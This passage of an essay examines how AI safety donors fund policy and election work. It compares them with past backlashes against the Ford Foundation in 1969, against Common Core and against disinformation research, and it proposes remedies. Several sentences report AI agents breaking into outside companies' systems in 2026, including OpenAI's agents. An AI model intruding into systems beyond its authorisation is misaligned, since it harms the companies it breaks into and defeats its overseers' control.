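Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so when it gives to its own super PACs, the original donors can stay hidden. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in April 2026 that at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors had reached the group's super PACs. Anthropic was the only publicly known donor, and the terms of its first gift barred using the money to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from someone else.

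The hidden share then grew. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 to the super PAC that spent heavily on Alex Bores. At the end of June, Axios reported that Anthropic had given nothing since its first donation. Voters in the New York primary therefore probably saw many advertisements whose original funders they could not identify.

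Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 to the super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common, and some donors may have good reasons for privacy, such as working for a company whose executives fund the other side. But Public First Action's first policy demand is transparency from AI companies, and it is in a weak position to complain about secrecy when it won't say who funds its own campaigns.

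Leading the Future was more open about donors at the time, because its super PAC named all of them. But it also funds a 501(c)(4) that probably has other, undisclosed donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an Intercept investigation, reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

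Public First Action could solve most of its problem without a change in the law by asking people who want to fund election work to give directly to its super PACs, as Cohen did.

Some of the publicly named donors have stakes in AI companies, so the doubt about Anthropic's motives extends to them. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among a small group of companies and investors spending money to shape their own industry's rules, and critics told Politico that licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors. A more charitable interpretation is that both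 the investments and the donations come from concern about safety. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz's pledge removes most of his personal gain, but a more valuable Anthropic would still give his philanthropy more money to influence policy with.

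### When the donor fears a catastrophe

A donor who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may consider all these questions unimportant. If she believes a law would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and about eight billion people are alive, she would put its expected benefit at 80 million lives, not counting future generations. Compared with that, a secret donation or a fellow with an undeclared sponsor may seem trivial to her.

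But the calculation rests on the donor's own estimate, which other people dispute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that the focus on cataclysmic AI risk was "speculative science fiction". Many well-informed people disagree with him, including some who build the technology. Still, a donor can't settle the dispute by assuming she is right and claiming extra influence on that basis.

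Her opponents could make the same calculation. Around 60 million people die each year, so an investor who expects AI to cure most diseases could conclude that delaying it by a year would cause tens of millions of deaths. Someone else might fear that strict rules would let a dictatorship develop the most powerful systems first. Many opponents of abortion believe that it kills hundreds of thousands of children a year in the United States, and they could use that belief to excuse the anonymous gifts that funded campaigns to confirm conservative judges. A rule that gave more influence to whoever feared the worst outcome would help all of them and encourage exaggeration.

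High stakes are a good reason to spend more and act quickly, but a much weaker reason to hide the money or avoid debate. The experts who wanted to secure Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 also feared a catastrophe and had only weeks to act. They took their case to senators of both parties, and the Senate then held a recorded vote.

A donor can correctly identify a danger and still support the wrong remedy. For example, a donor worried about AI might have sincerely backed a halt to development at GPT-4's level, which Leicht now considers unworkable. Critics are more likely to find such mistakes before they become law if they can see the proposal and know who is funding it.

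## Political backlash against donor-funded policy work

Donors who are open about their money and plans can still provoke a political reaction. The clearest American example is the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which Congress passed soon after the Ford Foundation, then the country's largest, began funding voter registration and fights over city schools. The act still governs private foundations, and it created the lobbying tax that AI safety funders have to work around.

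### The Ford Foundation and the Tax Reform Act of 1969

Congress had distrusted foundations for years. A family could give company shares to its own foundation, take a tax deduction and keep control of the company. Wright Patman, a populist Democrat from Texas, began investigating in 1961 and produced more than 5,000 pages of reports, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. In 1965 the Treasury reported serious abuses at a minority of foundations. About half of the 213 large business holdings it examined had paid the foundation nothing that year. The Treasury proposed a ban on financial dealings between foundations and their donors, a minimum yearly payout and limits on business holdings. Congress did not act on the proposals for four years.

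McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, took over the Ford Foundation in 1966 and moved it into civil rights and city politics. In 1967 Ford gave $175,000 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group, partly to register voters. More than 25,000 people registered, most of them black, and Carl Stokes won by 1,851 votes to become the first black mayor of a major American city (Capital Research Center, *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election*, 2021). If few of those people would have registered anyway, a net gain for Stokes of eight votes per hundred registrants would have been enough to decide the election.

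Ford also paid for an experiment in local control of schools in Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a mostly black part of Brooklyn, which led to a teachers' strike. After Robert Kennedy's assassination, Ford gave $131,000 to eight of his former aides for travel and study. The *New York Times* reported these grants less than a week before a House committee began hearings on foundations in February 1969 (Fishman 2020, *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*).

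The hearings went badly for the foundations. Patman complained that the Rockefeller Foundation had spent $1.6 million in India and nothing in Arkansas, the committee chairman's state. John Rooney, a Brooklyn Democrat, said a rich opponent had used his own foundation to campaign against him, announcing grants on visits to churches and community groups. Rooney warned his colleagues that it could happen to them. Bundy then defended the Kennedy grants as educational. One member said he had arrived friendly to foundations and left thinking that somebody had to bring them "down a peg". In May, Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court after the public learned that a financier's foundation had secretly agreed to pay him $20,000 a year for life.

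Troyer, in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, traces most of the act's political rules to particular complaints:

| Complaint | Rule for private foundations |
|---|---|
| Rooney's opponent gave out grants during a primary | No spending to influence a specific election |
| Ford paid for voter registration in Cleveland during a close race | No funding of voter drives, except through nonpartisan groups active in at least five states and in more than one election period |
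| Ford supported Kennedy's former aides | Tax officials must approve the selection procedure before a foundation gives individuals travel or study grants |
| Grantees in Ocean Hill-Brownsville managed Ford's money carelessly | The foundation must monitor grants to groups that are not public charities, and report on them |
| Ford's grantees tried to influence New York's decision on school control | A tax on lobbying, with few exceptions |

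Previously, foundations could lobby as long as lobbying was not a "substantial" part of their work, so the largest ones could do a lot of it. The only penalty was loss of tax exemption, and the IRS rarely imposed it. The new penalties were easier to impose. Under the United States Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* (1994), a foundation that spent $1 million on lobbying owed $100,000, and another $1 million if it failed to correct the mistake.

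Congress also adopted the Treasury's main financial proposals and added a tax on foundations' investment income. The rate was 4%, down from the 7.5% the House committee had wanted, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970). The final votes were 381 to 2 in the House and 71 to 6 in the Senate, but they are weak evidence of how members viewed foundations because the same act cut most people's taxes.

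Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee wanted to end foundations' tax exemption after 25 years. A committee compromised on 40 years, but the full Senate rejected the limit by 69 to 15. Congress also dropped a Treasury proposal that would have limited donors and their associates to a quarter of a foundation's board seats after 25 years. Congress therefore restricted foundations' political activity but let donors' families control them indefinitely.

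Troyer argues that the act's financial rules answered concerns going back two decades, so the act was not simply an angry reaction to Bundy. He helped draft the Treasury report, which gives him a reason to see the law as carefully considered, but the dates support his account. But the Treasury had not asked for the political rules, which followed directly from what the committee heard about Ford and about Rooney's opponent.

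Black leaders also saw the backlash as a reaction against the civil rights movement. Whitney Young of the National Urban League told senators that white groups had used foundation money for years, and that "the rules are changing only when you are about to be benefited". The Ford Foundation's voter registration grants had particularly offended Southern officials, some of whom would have opposed the drives no matter who paid for them.

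The number of new foundations fell sharply after 1969. Fishman attributes this mainly to the new tax treatment of donated shares and the limits on business holdings. Congress relaxed some of the tax rules in 1984. The historian Stanley Katz, quoted by the Capital Research Center, thought the 1969 act also frightened the major foundations into being "ostentatiously careful" about taking strong positions. But Olin, Scaife and other conservative donors built their legal movement under the same rules, so the act did not stop foundations from changing policy.

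### The Common Core school standards

The Common Core standards list what American pupils should learn in mathematics and English each school year. In 2008, two advocates asked Bill Gates to pay for national standards, and within two years almost every state had adopted them. *How Bill Gates pulled off the swift Common Core revolution* (Layton, 2014) quotes Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that dozens of states signed up with little discussion before the standards existed.

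The Gates Foundation spent more than $200 million to develop the Common Core standards and build political support for them. Layton reports that the foundation funded both major teachers' unions and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had often clashed with the unions. The Obama administration then used federal money to reward states that adopted common standards, at a time when the recession had left states short of money.

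The Common Core standards had broad support among organisations, but less among parents and teachers. Many conservatives came to see the standards as a federal takeover of local schools. On the left, the education historian Diane Ravitch called their adoption an "educational coup" in *The Inside Story of How Bill Gates Bought the Common Core Standards* (2014). Indiana, South Carolina and Oklahoma had pulled out by June 2014, reducing the number of participating states from 45 to 42. According to WGBH's *Tough Week for the Common Core* (2014), states that left would spend tens of millions of dollars on new standards, materials and training.

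The foundation admitted in 2016 that it had underestimated the resources schools would need and had "missed an early opportunity" to involve teachers, parents and communities. A commentator in Education Next pointed out that he had warned of both problems in 2011.

Gates's money made it possible for states to adopt the Common Core standards quickly, and the speed left few local people ready to defend them. But much of the anger was about schools rather than Gates's funding. Education Week (2016) reported that the uproar was greatest where states used pupils' test scores to judge teachers. Newsday's *Bill Gates foundation we miscalculated Common Core reforms* reported that New York parents kept record numbers of children out of the new tests. Those parents would probably have objected to the tests even if the state had paid for everything.

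The Common Core's name also became a liability. In a 2014 Education Next poll, 53% of Americans supported the Common Core, but 68% supported shared standards when the question left out the name. By then opponents had organised and had their own donors, though Bellwether, an education consultancy, doubted that they matched the supporters' resources. Most states kept the standards or something close to them, and no law punished the foundation. The backlash mainly hurt schools and the idea of national standards, which few politicians now want to revive.

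### Research on online disinformation

After Russian interference in the 2016 election, donors and government agencies paid universities to study how false stories spread online. In 2019 the Knight Foundation committed nearly $50 million to research on technology and democracy. Craigslist founder Craig Newmark gave $5 million towards the new Stanford Internet Observatory.

During the 2020 election, the observatory joined the University of Washington and two other organisations in tracking false claims about voting. They reported some posts to social media companies, which removed, labelled or restricted about 35% of the links they received. The researchers said the companies made their own decisions. Government agencies were also in contact with the project, and critics said the arrangement let officials suppress speech through universities.

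Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and gave journalists internal messages about the company's contacts with officials and researchers. House Republicans began an investigation in 2023 and demanded the researchers' emails. A legal group founded by Stephen Miller, one of Trump's advisers, sued some of the researchers. Stanford spent millions of dollars on lawyers. In 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff and stopped studying elections, though the University of Washington's centre survived. Stanford denied that it had given in to pressure and said the original grants were running out. Both explanations could be true, since a centre under investigation is harder to fund.

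In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the people challenging the government's contacts with social media companies had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether those contacts were legal. The researchers' opponents still got what they wanted in April 2025, when the National Science Foundation began cancelling federal grants for research on misinformation.

The critics' best point was about academics who both studied false claims and told a company which posts might break its rules, during an election and alongside officials. People whose posts were then removed had a reasonable complaint, even if every report was accurate. But research on false claims can be wrong without silencing anyone, so that complaint doesn't justify cancelling research by people who never reported a post.

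### Pressure on large liberal foundations

The federal government began to pressure liberal foundations themselves in 2025. In January, President Trump ordered agencies to identify possible investigations into diversity programmes at large organisations, including foundations with more than $500 million in assets. In May, the House passed a tax bill that would have raised the tax on investment income from 1.39% to 10% for foundations with at least $5 billion. A foundation earning $600 million a year would have paid $60 million instead of about $8 million. The Senate removed the increase.

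In August, Trump called for racketeering charges against George Soros, whose Open Society Foundations fund many liberal causes. The *New York Times* then reported that a senior Justice Department official had told federal prosecutors to plan investigations of the foundations. After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September, Vice President JD Vance attacked Open Society and the Ford Foundation and complained about their tax treatment. Trump signed a memorandum that month telling officials to investigate who funds political violence. Open Society said it opposed violence and called the accusations politically motivated. More than a hundred foundations signed a joint statement defending their freedom to give.

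In 1969 Congress held public hearings and wrote rules that bound every private foundation, whatever its politics. The threats of 2025 mostly came from the executive branch and singled out the president's opponents. A foundation can adapt to a general rule, but changing its conduct offers less protection from an official who has already chosen it as a target.

### Attacks on AI safety funders

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money" had caused public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups working on extreme risks from AI and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors connected with effective altruism, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited a survey in which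 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Weiss-Blatt's map supports part of this. The professional field does depend on a few rich people, as its own funders say. The survey does not show that they changed public opinion, since it found similar doubts in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where American donors had spent far less on advocacy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction that billionaires talk about. Voters' complaints about data centres and the cost of living in 2026 fit Adelstein's view better than Sacks's.

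The attacks grew in September 2026. AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer, and several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development. On 14 September, Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and a "sick conspiracy" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called effective altruism "pretty dystopian" on Fox News. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration also spread pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

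In a memo that then circulated in the White House, one of Trump's political advisers accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built their network. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) notes that Amodei denies being a member. The adviser also pointed to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led Open Philanthropy. The caricature is unfair, but the family connection gives the public good reason to ask how independent a funder is from a company that would be subject to the rules the funder supports.

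Hostility also came from the left, as it had over the Common Core. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' claims about safety were false, but the donor had invested in an AI company.

### The comparison with disinformation research

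Some conservatives think AI safety is repeating the history of disinformation research. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a system in which each part benefits the others. AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and public fear creates demand for more testing. People who have invested in AI companies also fund some of the groups that assess them. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, adds that some people have moved between disinformation research and AI safety. It fears that whoever defines "safe" AI will gain power over what these systems tell people.

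Several parts of this criticism are true. Dustin Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic and funds AI safety research. Ploughshares funded both advocates and reporting on the same issue, and the reporting grant embarrassed it during the Iran deal controversy. But testing whether a model can break into a company's network is quite different from judging whether a voter's post is true, because other engineers can repeat the test and the result does not depend on anyone's politics. The comparison is much stronger when evaluators judge a model's political answers. A donor could reduce the risk of backlash by keeping that work out of the groups that test for catastrophic dangers.

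In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, Wang (2026) alleges that the push for AI safety measures in July 2026 was a premeditated campaign. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's agents on 21 July. Two days later, members of Congress from both parties introduced AI safety bills. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight, helped organise the letter. Wang cites the speed of the response and the overlapping funders as evidence.

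The speed does suggest that advocates had prepared. The nuclear experts who brought a study to the Senate in 1991 had also prepared, and field-building mostly pays for such preparation. The break-in happened, so the preparation doesn't mean that anyone invented the danger. Some of the alleged ties are also weak. Wang links one of Guidelight's leaders to Sam Bankman-Fried through a job at Longview Philanthropy, which had received money from Bankman-Fried's fund. But that person became a director at Longview in 2024, more than a year after Bankman-Fried's business collapsed.

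The critics of donor-funded policy work also have funders. The New York Post publicised a report in which the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, said that donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. That figure probably includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI, since Coefficient also funds work on malaria and farm animals. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* noted that the Post quoted the head of Build American AI without saying who funded the group. Its money comes from Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 a video.

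### What the attacks have done so far

The September campaign did not calm the public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that feeling against AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The increase can't be attributed to the attacks, because Americans were also hearing about AI agents breaking into companies and about executives asking for a slowdown. The poll shows only that the attacks were too weak to reverse the effect of that news.

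Attacks can also work on a smaller audience. Most voters have never heard of Coefficient Giving, but a Republican senator's staff may now hesitate to meet one of its grantees. Anthropic had been distancing itself from effective altruism since at least 2025. Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could break up an emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. AI safety groups have not yet suffered losses like the Stanford observatory's, but those took more than a year to reach their full extent.

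### What came before each reaction

| | Ford and the 1969 Act | Common Core | Disinformation research | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated funding | Yes | Yes | Partly, with government money too | Yes |
| Partisan identity | Liberal | Bipartisan, then tied to Obama | Seen as hostile to Trump | People mostly left-leaning, allies in both parties |
| Speed without public consent | In Cleveland and Brooklyn | Very high | High in 2020 | Slow at first, much faster since 2023 |
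| Wealthy opponents | Few | Some, later on | Musk and conservative donors | AI companies and investors |
| Scandal | Kennedy grants and the payments to Fortas | None of that size | Twitter's internal messages | Bankman-Fried's fraud |
| Main cost | Lasting limits on all private foundations | Three states gone by mid-2014 and a damaged cause | A leading centre gutted, grants cancelled | Hostile administration, nervous allies |

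AI safety has every item on the list to some degree, but the list is a poor way to predict a backlash because all four columns describe cases where one occurred. Choosing cases this way repeats the error of studying only successful movements. The Koch network was rich, concentrated and partisan, and it faced many hostile articles but no new law like the 1969 act. Senate Democrats subpoenaed Leonard Leo in 2024, and he refused to comply and faced no serious consequences. Both had powerful allies in a major party when their opponents wanted to act.

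Democrats controlled Congress in 1969, but Ford's friends in the party did not protect it. Rooney was himself a Democrat, and members of both parties could imagine a rich man's foundation paying for a campaign against them. This precedent is relevant to AI safety donors because groups on their side now spend millions of dollars to defeat sitting members, including Democrats such as Jimmy Gomez. The super PACs are legally separate from the foundations, but an angry legislator may not care much about the difference.

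### Opposition that would have come anyway

Some of the hostility to AI safety groups is unrelated to who funds them. Trump's allies in Congress tried to block state AI laws in 2025, before most of the attacks on effective altruism. The administration says regulation would help China catch up, and companies expect it to cost them money. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, would still have opposed the same bills if small donors had funded the groups supporting them.

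One way to estimate how much the funding adds to a backlash is to look at which arguments opponents choose. Lobbyists who dislike a testing rule can say that it is expensive or badly written. They attack the donors when that is more persuasive, usually because the public already likes the rule. By this reasoning, the attacks of September 2026 were partly a sign of weakness, since the administration was losing the argument about risk and the funding was a better target than the policy. In Cleveland, by contrast, opponents objected to Ford's money itself because they believed that it had changed an election.

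Changing the funding can resolve a complaint about funding, but it won't satisfy a company that objects to the law itself. A donor who keeps making concessions to such a company may weaken its grantees without reducing the company's opposition.

### Remedies

Disclosing funding is worthwhile, but it does not prevent attacks. Weiss-Blatt could map the field largely because its main funders publish their grants, and Wang used Encode's own list of supporters. Secret funding has done more damage when exposed, as it did to Fortas and George Mason University, because critics who find one hidden grant can suggest that there are many more.

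Having many funders protects a group's income and makes it harder to portray as one person's instrument. Congress applied this idea in 1969 to nonpartisan groups that use foundation money to register voters, which may get no more than 25% of their support from any one exempt organisation. Few AI safety groups would meet that limit today. New donors help less if they all come from the same companies and social circles, because critics will reasonably describe them as one network. Leicht's case for many separate channels depends on donors having real disagreements.

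Grantees from both parties offer better protection against backlash if they have their own reasons to care about the issue. The Gates Foundation paid organisations across the political spectrum to support the Common Core, but their support helped little once parents and teachers turned against it. An AI safety group with Republican staff, Republican funders and a record on national security would be harder to dismiss than a liberal group that had hired one Republican lobbyist.

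Donors can also admit real faults early. Troyer recalls that foundation witnesses repeatedly told the 1969 committee that nothing was seriously wrong, and that members grew angrier each time. The Treasury had already documented the abuses. If the foundations had offered to fix these abuses, they might have kept the argument away from their political work and on financial rules, where they were going to lose anyway.

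Staying out of elections is the remedy with the strongest historical support, but it is also the hardest to follow. The Ford Foundation got into the most trouble for funding a voter drive during a close race and giving grants to a politician's staff. A donor who funds research and fellowships could leave campaigns to other people. But Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and candidates who favour AI rules will want help. If one donor pays for both kinds of work, the researchers and fellows will share the blame for campaign advertisements they had no part in. Donors who want to fund both should at least expect this and decide beforehand which they would give up.
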